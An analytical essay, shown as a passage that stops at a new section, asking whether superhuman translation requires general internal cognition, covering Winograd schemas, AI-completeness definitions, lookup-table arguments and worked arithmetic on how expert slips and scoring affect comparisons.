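# Does superhuman performance on a narrow task require general internal cognition?

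## The argument and its premises

Machine translation software turns text in one language into text in another. It is an example of a service, meaning an AI system that its makers offer for one kind of task, with a fixed kind of input and output. The text can be about any subject, including leases, hymns, protein chemistry, and jokes about politicians unknown abroad. If such a program translated better than the best human translators, what would have to be going on inside it?

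According to one line of argument, superhuman performance on a narrow task such as translation requires a great deal of general cognition. Translators often encounter sentences that nobody can translate correctly without knowing something about the world and reasoning from it, and these sentences can come from any subject. A program that beat expert translators would therefore need broad knowledge and general reasoning. The same argument applies to forecasting events, reviewing code, and other tasks where the input has a fixed form but can concern any subject.

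Pronouns give the simplest examples. English "they" has no gender, whereas French makes the writer choose between *elles*, for a group of women, and *ils*, for men or a mixed group. *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (Davis, 2016) gives an example in which Fred and George knock on the door of Jane and Susan's apartment. The French needs *elles* if the sentence ends "but they did not answer" and *ils* if it ends "but they did not get an answer". Grammar doesn't settle the choice, but a human translator gets both right by knowing what happens when people knock on doors. Researchers call such pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, whose 1970 doctoral thesis included an example in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit to demonstrate because they "feared" or "advocated" violence. Winograd was already making a point about translation, since "they" becomes *ils* when the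 councilmen feared violence and *elles* when the women advocated it.

Davis also gives a general method: whenever the target language forces a distinction that the source language leaves open, someone can write a sentence in which only background knowledge supplies the missing information. For example, German *ihre* can mean "her" or "their", which English must distinguish. If Marie finds five abandoned kittens in the cellar, *ihre Mutter* is the kittens' mother if she has died, and Marie's mother if she is displeased. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) gives an example in the other direction. The German word for shovel is feminine and the word for rake is masculine, so anyone translating "it" into German must know which tool it refers to.

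Many ambiguous sentences are much easier than this. If women stopped taking some pills because "they were carcinogenic", a crude rule about which adjectives go with which nouns is enough to show that "they" means the pills. The kitten example is a tail case, meaning a rare input whose correct answer depends on knowledge or reasoning that common inputs do not need. Much of the argument depends on how many tail cases a translator has to get right to count as better than the experts.

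This matters because some proposals for safe AI would build it out of specialised services, and people who discuss them often infer a limited capability from a limited function. The proposal closest to the translation example is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), which Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, offers as a model of how advanced AI could develop. It replaces one general agent with many task-focused services, including the service of developing new services. Drexler thinks a good translator would ideally know a lot, and would be safe because its task is bounded. But it is easy to infer limited capability anyway, as when Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence*, explains the idea by saying that nobody could ask a campaign-running service to design a rocket, any more than they could ask Photoshop to run a spreadsheet. Photoshop has nothing inside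 it that could run a spreadsheet, but the dispute is over whether a superhuman campaign strategist would also have nothing inside it that could help with a rocket.

### Four things that can be narrow

"Narrow" can describe at least four things about an AI system. The first is its interface, meaning the form of its inputs and outputs. The translator has a narrow interface, with no access to a web browser or a bank account. The second is the range of subjects its inputs can cover, which for the translator is unlimited. The third is the knowledge inside the system, which may cover one subject or thousands. The fourth is its goals, meaning whether the system works only towards its current output or towards some state of the world next year.

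A chess program is narrow in its interface, inputs, goals and knowledge. Its inputs count as narrow because they are all chess positions, though there are far more of these than anyone could list. The translator has a narrow interface, an open range of inputs and, if its makers built it properly, narrow goals. Whether its knowledge is narrow is an open question, which its interface and goals don't settle.

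Published definitions of narrow AI tend to combine facts about training with facts about capability. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building autonomous general-purpose AI that outperforms people, defines narrow AI as AI that developers deliberately train for one task or a few, that needs retraining for new tasks, and whose scope is predictable. A chess program may play moves that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. However, a system trained on one task can still have broad abilities, as Aguirre concedes in a footnote on language models. Developers at first train these models only to predict text, so some people call them narrow. He thinks this is misleading, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the resulting system is surprisingly general. This is the argument about the translator, applied to text prediction.

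Other definitions have even less to do with what a system contains. In the independently published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) sorts systems by how many settings people must choose by hand before training. Narrow systems have many such settings, adaptive systems have none, and general systems have none and also form their own goals. By this definition, a translation system could stop being narrow because its developers automated the choice of settings, even if its knowledge stayed the same.

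### World models and reusable reasoning

In this argument, general internal cognition means having both a broad world model and reasoning that the system reuses across unrelated subjects. A system could have either without the other.

We learn little from the claim that a network "has a world model" until we know which meaning of the term is intended. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that researchers apply it to predictive models of physical dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the term has no accepted definition. It notes that a video generator may be called a world model even though it cannot predict the effects of an action, while a small model that plans well in a simple setting may seem too limited to qualify. According to *Agentic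 World Modeling* (2026), papers can therefore report strong progress under one meaning and be incomparable under another.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that experimenters can test. Let $w$ be a state of the world. Some process $\alpha$, such as a camera or a crowd of people writing reviews, turns it into the network's input. The early part of the network, $f_1$, turns the input into internal activations. The network contains a world model if a function $g$ can read a simplified picture of the world off those activations, and the picture matches the one that a function $\varphi$ gives when someone applies it to the world directly:

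$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$$

As it stands, this is nearly empty, because a complicated enough $g$ could compute the picture by itself. So Li and colleagues require both functions to be simple. For $g$ that commonly means linear; for $\varphi$ it may mean something a person can describe, such as the mood of a review. They also call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could recover the same picture directly from the input. For example, counts of which words occur near which others contain rough linear information about geography, so if a network's input includes such counts, a map inside it may come from the input rather than from anything the network learned.

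Two of their examples bear on the translator. A program can predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences. It would be odd to say that this program has a model of the game, so perfect accuracy alone does not establish a world model. The other example is a network that researchers trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the writer was pleased. This fits the definition, but it is a world model of only one thing. For the argument about translators to work, the translator must have far more: information from which it can predict how some part of the world behaves, which is the sense of "world model" that matters here, and that information must cover a wide range of subjects.

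Reasoning is a separate question. In Davis's standard example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it's too large", and a reader works out that "it" is the trophy. The same inference about containers works for a sofa and a lift. A system's reasoning is reusable if one procedure inside it handles both cases. A system with separate patterns for luggage and furniture may give the same answers without any reusable reasoning. A solver for logic puzzles applies the same steps whatever the symbols stand for, so its reasoning is reusable even though it contains no facts about the world.

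Neither part includes wanting anything. Alexander imagines a superintelligent Google Translate that handles multilingual puns but has no wish to take over the world, or even to get better at translating. He also asks how hard it is to separate agency from cognition, and does not claim to know. The question of what the translator contains comes first. Some definitions of general intelligence make agency and cognition hard to tell apart. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), for instance, treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. A translator confined to a text box would score badly by that definition, whatever cognition it contained.

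### Which humans, which measure, which inputs

The argument also needs a definition of "superhuman". Here it has to mean scoring above the best human practitioners on a stated measure. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, show that claims about "human level" depend heavily on the benchmark and on who was available to take the test. They cite a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts in the field average about 70 percent and leading models score 85 to 88. The models beat the average expert, but these scores don't show whether they would beat the best one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a different comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That baseline is sensible for broad abilities but doesn't work for translation, since most such adults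 cannot translate Finnish into Korean at all.

Superhuman performance can also be hard to measure. A chess program can demonstrate it by beating the champion. But in many other tasks people write the answer key, so the scoring assumes that the human is right, as *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out. A translation that improves on the reference version can lose marks for differing from it. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined the language benchmarks of its day and found no real evidence for the superhuman claims that researchers had based on them, or for human superiority. The models have changed greatly since then, but a badly designed test still can't show whether they or humans are better.

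Performance also depends on the choice of inputs. Average-case performance is success over the inputs that usually occur, while worst-case performance is success on the hardest input anyone could supply. The gap between them can be large, as old translation software shows. In July 2016 Davis could not construct an English sentence that any program would translate with a feminine plural pronoun. The programs used the masculine *ils* even for girls who sang a song and danced. This is wrong, but the masculine form is almost certainly more common in ordinary text, so a program that always chose it would usually be right.

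A system can even beat experts this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sentence in a hundred is a tail case. A human expert mistranslates 2 percent of sentences of every kind, out of haste or fatigue. The machine mistranslates half a percent of the ordinary sentences and every tail case. Its total error rate is about 1.5 percent, so it beats the expert on average despite failing every sentence that required the rarer knowledge. Real systems needn't be this extreme, though *Strange Intelligence* expects AI to mix superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within one domain. Whether such errors matter depends on whether the person picking the inputs is trying to make the system fail, as someone hiding a flaw from a code-reviewing system is and a tourist translating a menu is not.

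### The five premises

The argument runs as follows. The last two premises are really conclusions from the ones before them, but each can fail in its own way.

1. The inputs range over an open domain. Users may supply text on any subject, including subjects that did not exist when the developers trained the system. What counts here is variety of subject matter; a very large number of possible inputs, as in chess, is not enough.

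2. Beating experts requires getting tail cases right. This depends on the measure. A plain average may not require it, as the invented numbers show, while a measure that penalised serious mistakes heavily might.

3. No feasible table or set of local rules covers the tail. "Feasible" is essential. In principle a table could hold the correct translation of every text up to a given length, just as one can hold every game of tic-tac-toe. The claim is that no one could ever build or store it, and that piling up rules like the one about carcinogenic pills would not get there either.

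4. So the system must hold a broad world model and reason with it. This contains two claims, and the evidence might support broad knowledge without supporting reusable reasoning. It also assumes that nothing else would do the job, and that kind of assumption has a poor record: people once expected a champion chess program to need general intelligence.

5. So a narrow function does not show narrow cognition. Someone who knows only that a system translates, and translates superbly, cannot conclude that it is able to do little else.

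The fifth premise is easy to accept in a weak form. A general-purpose chatbot behind a web page that only accepts text for translation is a narrow service with a general system inside it. This one example is enough to show, without premises 2 to 4, that a system's function is a poor guide to what is inside it. But it leaves open whether a developer could build a superhuman translator without a general system inside. According to the strong form of the argument, any system that beats the best translators will have general cognition inside, whatever its developers intended. That claim depends on premises 2, 3 and 4, and it fails if any of them is false.

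## What it means to call a task AI-complete

Long before the debate over services, AI researchers called a task AI-complete if it supposedly couldn't be solved without solving artificial intelligence in general. They used the term for tasks like translation, which look narrow. If translation is AI-complete in some strict sense, the strong form of the argument might seem to follow.

The word "complete" comes from complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve. Its main tool is the reduction, a quick procedure that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that solving the second also solves the first. "Quick" here means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. For example, the problem of timetabling exams so that no student has two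 at once reduces to colouring a network. Each exam is a point, two points are linked if some student takes both exams, and linked points must have different colours. Each colour is a time slot, so a fast program for colouring networks can also be used to timetable exams quickly. A problem is hard for a class of problems if everything in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

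The best-known complete problems are the NP-complete ones. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

AI researchers borrowed the word "complete" without its mathematical definition. Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist, coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s. Erik Mueller's 1987 doctoral thesis called daydreaming AI-complete, on the grounds that a solution to any one AI problem would solve all the others. By 1991, the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, had an entry that described such problems as "just too hard" and gave vision and natural language as examples. It added that these problems may look modular, but that every attempt to solve them so far had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to require.

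Stuart Shapiro set out the idea more formally in a 1992 encyclopedia entry on AI, which listed natural language, problem solving, vision, and knowledge representation and reasoning as AI-complete areas. *Artificial Intelligence*, a later revision of the entry, adds learning and robotics. Shapiro calls an area AI-complete if solving it is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. For language, he argues that people have put, or could put, virtually all human knowledge into words, and that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge. He concludes that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system.

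That conclusion goes further than the premises, because something can contain encyclopedic knowledge without being able to reason, as an encyclopedia does. The argument for vision is even weaker, because Shapiro makes it conditional on taking "interpreting" broadly enough. The same entry describes an approach to AI that uses any technique that gets a task done, including ones a generally intelligent being probably wouldn't use. If such a technique worked for translation, a system could translate well without being generally intelligent.

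### Yampolskiy's definitions

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to make the term as strict as NP-completeness. Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, starts from an imaginary device called the Human Oracle. It takes in a string of text or data and returns the string that people would produce in response. One version, HumanBest, can do whatever any human mind can do. Another, HumanAverage, returns the average decision of all human minds. His definitions are these:

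- A problem is an AI problem if the Human Oracle can solve it. It is AI-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time algorithm can convert any AI problem into it.
- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time, whether or not people can solve it.
- A problem is AI-easy if an ordinary computer could solve it in polynomial time with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

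His first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. People can pass it, so it is an AI problem. Any problem that the Human Oracle can solve can be converted into a Turing test, because it consists of an input string and an output string. The judge can send the input as a question and expect the output as the answer. Copying the question into the conversation takes hardly any time. Chess doesn't allow this conversion because a board can hold only a limited amount of information, and nobody can set up a question about leases as a chess position.

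Further reductions show that other problems are AI-complete. A program that could answer any question, including questions that refer back to earlier ones, could pass the Turing test. A program that understood speech could answer written questions with the help of text-to-speech software. Yampolskiy classifies programming as AI-hard but not AI-complete, because some assignments, such as "Write a program to pass Turing Test", may be beyond any human. He lists machine translation only as a likely candidate, without a proof.

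The proof for the Turing test assumes an unusually demanding judge. Most people asked about protein chemistry say they have no idea, and a program can say that too. The conversion works only if the judge expects the best answer any human could give, which makes the test much harder than passing for an ordinary person.

Letting the conversion be any polynomial-time algorithm also creates a problem. Suppose that a computer could imitate human thought with only a polynomial slowdown. Then the conversion algorithm could answer the original question itself and encode a "yes" as a chess position in which White has checkmate in one move, and a "no" as a position in which White doesn't. Spotting checkmates in one would then be AI-complete. Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a Theory of AI Completeness*, noted that their own classification would collapse in the same way if intelligence can be mechanised,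 and suggested restricting the machines it allows. The term is informative only if the conversion is simple, like copying out a question.

### Measuring the share left to a person

Shahaf and Amir ask how much of the work on a problem a machine has to hand to a human, rather than sorting problems into complete and incomplete. Their model is a computer connected to a black box that stands for a person. The computer can send the person a question at any point and continue once it has the answer. They measure an algorithm's complexity by both the person's work and the machine's work. They mostly look for the smallest human share that still lets the machine finish in polynomial time.

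Their simplest example is a list of *n* numbers that a person can label as above or below some threshold, which the machine doesn't know. The machine could ask about every number, which takes *n* answers. But it could also sort the list, ask about the middle number, discard the half that this settles, and repeat. The person then gives about log *n* answers, or roughly 20 for a million numbers:

$$\langle O(n),\,O(n)\rangle \quad\text{becomes}\quad \langle O(\log n),\,O(n\log n)\rangle$$

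The method still works if the human makes mistakes. If each answer is right with some fixed probability other than one half, the machine can repeat its questions and take majority votes, using about log² *n* answers. If the person is usually wrong, the machine can reverse the answers.

Reading a printed text takes even less human help. If every page has the same font and orientation, a person has to identify each symbol only once, so the amount of human work stays constant however long the book is. In the Turing test, the person has to supply every reply.

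The number of questions a machine asks a person isn't always a good measure of the help it gets. Shahaf and Amir imagine two programs that look for a chair in a photograph. One shows a person a shrunken copy of the whole picture, while the other shows only the corner it has selected as the chair's likely location. The two images can be the same size, but only the second program has narrowed the search. Shahaf and Amir therefore suggest also measuring how much of the original picture the person could reconstruct from what the program shows.

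This approach suits translation better than a yes-or-no label does. A program that translated ordinary sentences itself and asked a person about the rare cases would need little help with most texts, but it might need help with every line of a text that someone had filled with such cases.

### Turning any question into a pronoun

Other problems can also be reduced to translation, using the French pronouns *ils* and *elles*. Davis found that 33 of the 144 schemas in an online collection could plausibly be adapted to test a translator's choice of plural pronoun. Each depends on one particular piece of background knowledge, but with a small change, the correct pronoun can be made to depend on the answer to any question.

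1. Take any question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether 221 is a prime number.
2. Put it into a fixed frame: "Jane and Susan said that 221 is prime. Fred and George said that it isn't. I checked, and they were right."
3. Ask for a French translation.
4. Read the pronoun in the last sentence. *Elles avaient raison* means that the women were right, so 221 is prime. *Ils avaient raison* means that it isn't.
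5. Swap the names and ask again. A program that always writes *ils* will now give the opposite answer, which exposes it.

The right pronoun in step 4 is *ils*, because 221 is 13 times 17. Filling in the frame and reading off one word takes no arithmetic, so the answer must have come from the translator. Questions with longer answers need more rounds, one of which might test whether the first letter of the answer comes before N. A translator that got every such sentence right could therefore answer any question that has a definite answer. Some of those questions are beyond any human, so unrestricted translation would be AI-hard in Yampolskiy's sense. Translation restricted to questions that people can answer is arguably AI-complete.

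However, the reduction only works if the writer is honest and knows the answer. Translators convey what the writer meant, and a writer who wrongly thought that 221 was prime meant the women. The frame also depends on the language. Spanish speakers can say *tenían razón* with no pronoun, so a Spanish version would need something else that shows gender, such as an adjective.

The larger limitation is that real texts rarely contain such sentences. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, even ordinary Winograd schemas rarely appear in novels or newspapers, and Davis could write only about three an hour. Easier cases are common. In *Little Women*, for example, Mrs. March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby as tenderly as if it were her own, and readers can tell that "she" is Mrs. March. Resolving the pronoun takes some knowledge of babies and mothers,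 but pronouns in novels don't depend on facts about prime numbers. The reduction concerns worst-case performance, not the average score on ordinary text.

### What happened to the hard tasks

Several tasks with this kind of reputation have since been solved, at least in part. One is vision, which was on Shapiro's list. Another is passing CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, though the claim made about them was more modest. In *CAPTCHA*, the 2003 paper that set out the theory, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues said that any program able to pass one could be used to solve a "hard AI problem", meaning a problem that no existing program could solve and that the AI community agreed would be difficult to solve.

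The most familiar CAPTCHAs relied on the problem of reading distorted words, which turned out to be quite small. Von Ahn and colleagues described it as a fairly easy case, since a program only has to tell apart 62 letters and digits. They also defined success over a given distribution of inputs, so a program needs to handle only the images that the test usually generates. Machine learning soon broke many of these tests, as *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (2005) recounts. Designers made the puzzles harder, and according to *Soylent Grid*, the puzzles were becoming too difficult for people. The programs that beat these tests were good at reading characters, but their success gave no evidence about whether a machine could understand a street scene.

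The Winograd Schema Challenge was more ambitious. Hector Levesque, an AI researcher, proposed it in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. The organisers would pick one sentence at random from each pair of sentences and ask what its pronoun referred to. Since the two sentences have opposite answers, a rule such as "choose the most recent noun" would be right half the time. People score about 95 percent, and the creators thought a program would need common sense to come close.

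At the only Winograd schema competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58 percent on a set of 60 pronoun problems. Most of the other systems relied on knowledge their developers had added for the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original schemas to 2018, at 57.1 percent. In 2019, researchers took language models already trained on large amounts of text and trained them further on pronoun problems. Scores reached 72.5 percent in May and 90.1 percent in November.

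In a February 2011 email to Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter correctly predicted that people would solve the Winograd Schema Challenge with clever brute-force techniques that involved no understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, guessed that a smart graduate student could do it with the right resources. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* has as its lead author the graduate student whose system scored 72.5 percent.

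One explanation is that these tasks were never AI-complete. There is good evidence for this with the Winograd schemas. Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word associations could solve 37 of 273 test sentences. If a tree crashes through a roof and I have to get "it" repaired, a program can guess the roof because people often talk about repairing roofs. Elazar and colleagues found that scores dropped significantly once they used stricter scoring and controlled for clues in the data and for what the models had picked up in training. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, whose authors include two of the challenge's organisers, concludes that it was a mistake to think machines needed common sense to resolve pronouns, even though people use it.

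The other explanation is that AI systems solved the tasks by becoming more general. The specialised programs failed in 2016, and the model that succeeded three years later had first learned from text on many subjects. The same paper concedes that such models would probably solve schemas on subjects missing from the test, and that Elazar's criticism doesn't apply to models without the extra training on pronouns. Vision has moved in a similar direction. In 2022 DeepMind trained a single model, Gato, to caption images, hold conversations, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm.

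Reading distorted text probably never required general intelligence, since the programs that learned to do it stayed narrow. The same is probably true of the Winograd test, because models reached 90 percent on it in 2019, before anyone had built a system with reliable common sense. Today's models are much more general, but their success can't show that the test required generality, because less general models had already passed it. These conclusions deserve some suspicion, because people readily decide that a task never needed intelligence once a machine can do it. Shapiro complained that AI is "left with only its failures" because people stop counting the successes.

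None of this refutes the pronoun reduction, because the programs passed finite tests and no one has built a translator that gets every possible sentence right.

### What a solver can do and what it contains

The definitions have a more basic weakness as evidence about cognition, because they concern what someone could use a solver to do, regardless of what happens inside it. The program that colours networks can timetable exams without having any information about exams, because the person who drew the points and links supplied all of it. So even in complexity theory, a solver that can be used for every problem in a class needn't contain knowledge about all of them.

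In the sentence about 221, however, the frame adds nothing, so the answer has to come from the translator. But it could come from a giant lookup table like the one in the third premise, with no reasoning at the time of use. Yampolskiy's definitions allow such a table, because they limit how long the conversion may take but not how large the solver may be.

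## What rich inputs rule out, and what an average score leaves open

The standard example of a giant lookup table comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines a team that lists every conversation two people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one party's remarks all make sense. When a tester types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second line. It does the same after each reply, matching the whole conversation so far. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it could chat as well as his Aunt Bertha if the team modelled it on her.

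The table of translations in the third premise would be a simpler machine of the same kind. If the best living translators had written its entries with no time limit, it would outperform any of them working to a deadline.

McDermott (2013) disputes the verdict about the toaster. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, he points out that software might produce the table by automatically rewriting a working model of a mind. He thinks we should then credit the table with whatever mental states we would credit to the model. This dispute matters for translation only if someone could build the table.

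### Counting the inputs

Language software usually splits text into word pieces, which are short words or parts of longer ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, the number of possible inputs exactly 30 pieces long is

$$50{,}000^{30} \approx 9.3 \times 10^{140} \approx 10^{141}$$

Thirty pieces of text make a sentence or two. There are more possible inputs of that length than atoms in the observable universe, which common estimates put at around $10^{80}$, so a table with an entry for each input is impossible.

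That count is too high, because nearly all of these strings are gibberish. For a stricter count, we can use Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts. Thirty pieces come to perhaps 120 characters, which gives $2^{120}$, or about $10^{36}$, texts. If everyone on Earth wrote one translation per second, filling the table would take about $4 \times 10^{18}$ years.

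Very short inputs may be few enough to store. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. A large data centre could hold that many. But a translator needs the previous sentence to choose a pronoun, and on Block's assumption there are $10^{30}$ pairs of sensible sentences.

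None of this is a problem for Block, because he wants to refute a definition of intelligence and his machine only has to be logically possible. He suggests storing the tapes in infinitely divisible matter with the help of creatures the size of electrons. The third premise, however, is about tables that someone could build, and counting is enough to rule those out.

### What has to replace the table

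Hector Levesque, who proposed the Winograd challenge, used the size objection to argue from behaviour to inner structure. His *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) describes a person in a room who can't add but must return the sum of any list of twenty ten-digit numbers passed in from outside. The person uses Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. They find the chapter for the first number, then the section for the second, and continue until they reach the answer. The person isn't adding, but the book would need $10^{200}$ entries. Levesque put the limit of 2009 technology at $10^{20}$ entries, and the chance that a book of that size would include a random list is about one in $10^{180}$.

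Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It has a ten-by-ten table for combining two digits and a few short procedures for carrying, working down a column, and moving to the next column. Levesque says that a person who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of arithmetic. He also allows for stranger methods, such as working through the list with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. For him, any method that takes the numbers apart and combines stored results counts as addition, provided it extends easily to longer lists.

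Levesque was replying to John Searle, the philosopher who imagined a man answering messages in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Levesque argues that if nobody can fake the sums of twenty numbers, it's ludicrous to think someone could fake an unrestricted conversation. He admits that this last step is an analogy, since nobody knows what the Chinese rulebook would contain.

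The analogy supports the argument about translators less than it may seem to. Levesque's room has more possible lists of numbers than there are 30-piece texts, yet the solution fits in a pamphlet and contains information only about digits. So a large number of possible inputs can force a system to generalise to inputs it has never received without forcing it to have information about more than one subject.

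Trained networks can also generalise within a small domain without needing information about anything outside it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind? (2024)* describes a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It first memorised answers, then learned a general method, and finally lost what it had memorised. *Representation in large language models (2025)* recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a network to continue games of Othello, a board game, but left a quarter of the game tree out of its training data. The network still chose legal moves 99.98 percent of the time on a standard test set.

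Counting the possible inputs also doesn't rule out local rules. A rule that "carcinogenic" goes with pills rather than women takes one line to store and works in an unlimited number of sentences. Inputs are so numerous because people can phrase and combine facts in so many ways, not because there are $10^{141}$ facts. A disk could hold a billion facts about the world, but recognising which fact a new sentence depends on is hard.

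Another possibility is a table that returns the entry closest to the input, even without an exact match. *Representation in large language models* reports the suggestion that language models work somewhat like this. Such a table would do well on ordinary sentences that resemble stored ones, but it would struggle with Winograd pairs, because "they did not answer" and "they did not get an answer" are similar but need different French pronouns.

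*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity (2011)* describes a stronger reply to Searle without endorsing it. According to this reply, the only way to explain how a compact program could pass a conversation test in which the tester can ask anything is to suppose that the program contains abstract concepts and can reason. That may well be right for such a test, but the explanation depends on what answering the questions requires as well as on how many there are, and translation may require less.

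### From a sample to a capacity

Nobody can test a program on $10^{36}$ texts. A program could in principle have memorised only the thousand sentences in the test, so how could a good score show that it can handle any others?

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, answers with an idea from computer science. In an interactive proof, one party questions another at random until only a tiny, calculable chance of being fooled remains. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board with a red region of unknown size. If 75 of 100 darts land in the red, the region probably covers well over half the board. Suppose that a program can handle fewer than half of all possible inputs. The chance that it gets more than three quarters of $k$ random inputs right is at most

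$$e^{-k/16}$$

This is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs, and about 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000.

The second step is that a program that answers half of all possible inputs from memory must have room to store those answers. Shieber estimates very generously that the universe could hold $10^{200}$ bits. At one bit per character, the number of plausible texts passes that limit at around 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. Even if his estimate is too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the number of plausible 800-word texts would exceed the universe's capacity. So a program that passes enough random tests of that length almost certainly isn't looking up its answers in a table.

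Shieber's general capacity, though, only means handling at least half of all possible inputs. He says the threshold could be higher, but he doesn't want it at 100 percent, since people make mistakes too. A program could meet a threshold of 99 percent and still fail every tail case if tail cases made up less than 1 percent of inputs.

The proof also requires the tester to pick questions at random. Shieber warns about the "cooked demo", in which a tester keeps to topics that the program handles well and produces a transcript that impresses outsiders but not the people involved. Ordinary translation work isn't random either, because it is full of greetings, standard clauses and safety warnings, many of which a program can translate from memory.

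### How much a system must know to win on average

Block noted that people often misread sentences, get confused, and lose concentration when they are bored. A machine that only had to do as well as most people might therefore manage with small tables and a bag of tricks. McDermott complains that Block's giant table has led many people to assume that clever programmers always have such tricks available. For translation, we can use arithmetic to show how much the tricks would have to achieve.

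A hypothetical test has 10,000 sentences, of which 95 percent are easy. The other 5 percent are hard, and the correct reading of each depends on a different fact. Each has two possible readings, so a guess is right half the time.

A human expert gets all 9,500 easy sentences right and resolves 80 percent of the 500 hard ones, for a total of 9,900, or 99 percent. A system that is perfect on the easy sentences and guesses on the hard ones gets 9,750 right, or 97.5 percent, so it scores lower than the expert.

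To win, the system has to know many of the relevant facts. If it knows a share $k$ of them and guesses otherwise, it resolves $k + (1-k)/2$ of the hard sentences. That exceeds 80 percent only if $k$ is above 60 percent, which means more than 300 of the 500 facts. The facts come from many subjects, and the next test will use different ones, so the system needs to know most of the facts such sentences might depend on. Premise 2 therefore holds in this case, and so does the part of premise 4 about broad knowledge.

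Suppose the expert also gets 3 percent of the easy sentences wrong. Those 285 errors lower the expert's score to 96.15 percent, while the guessing system still scores 97.5 percent without knowing any of the facts. The expert scores lower than the guessing system whenever the expert's error rate on the easy sentences is above about 1.6 percent.

More generally, let $t$ be the share of hard sentences and $s$ the expert's slip rate on easy ones. With the other numbers unchanged, the system wins if

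$$k > 0.6 - \frac{2s(1-t)}{t}$$

The table gives the share of facts that the system must exceed.

| Hard sentences in the test | Expert never slips | Expert slips on 1% of easy sentences | Expert slips on 3% of easy sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 22% | no facts needed |
| 20% | 60% | 52% | 36% |
| 50% | 60% | 58% | 54% |

When hard sentences are rare, small differences in carefulness affect the average score more than large differences in knowledge, so it matters how the human experts worked. A system can easily beat a tired translator at the end of a long test by consistency alone, but it is much harder to beat one who checks every line or has a colleague revise the draft, since that translator makes few slips.

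The scoring matters just as much. Imagine that the expert still slips on 3 percent of the easy sentences, but each mistake on a hard sentence counts as ten easy ones, perhaps because an easy mistake is a misspelling and a hard one reverses the meaning of a contract. The guessing system then loses, as it does whenever a hard mistake counts for more than 1.9 easy ones. To win at ten to one, it would need to know roughly 49 percent of the facts.

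Besides consistency, speed and memory can also let a program win without much reasoning. If a test counts how many sentences each side translates correctly in an hour, a fast enough program will win even if it guesses at every hard sentence. Memory can help with the hard sentences too, since some are hard only because they contain the name of a drug or a village, and a program can store millions of names. A system that won this way would have broad knowledge of a sort, but its score would not be evidence of reusable reasoning.

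The example generously assumes that a system can be perfect on easy sentences with little knowledge. Easy sentences about leases, hymns and protein chemistry still require the vocabulary of all three and many associations between words, so even the guessing system probably needs some breadth to handle an open range of inputs. That breadth is still far from a world model, since a system can associate "tenant" with "rent" without being able to predict what happens when the tenant stops paying.

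Premise 2 therefore holds only where tail cases decide the comparison, which happens when the experts are careful, when the scoring penalises serious mistakes heavily, or when hard sentences are common. If someone who wanted the translator to fail submitted only hard sentences, the system would need more than 60 percent of the facts to win, however careless the expert was with easy ones.

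## What the theorems on world models prove

Premise 4 is that a superhuman translator must hold a broad world model and reason with it. Neither the number of possible inputs nor a high average score establishes this. A more direct approach is to prove that any system with a certain level of competence must contain a model of its surroundings. If such a proof applied to translators, premise 4 would hold whatever method their developers used.

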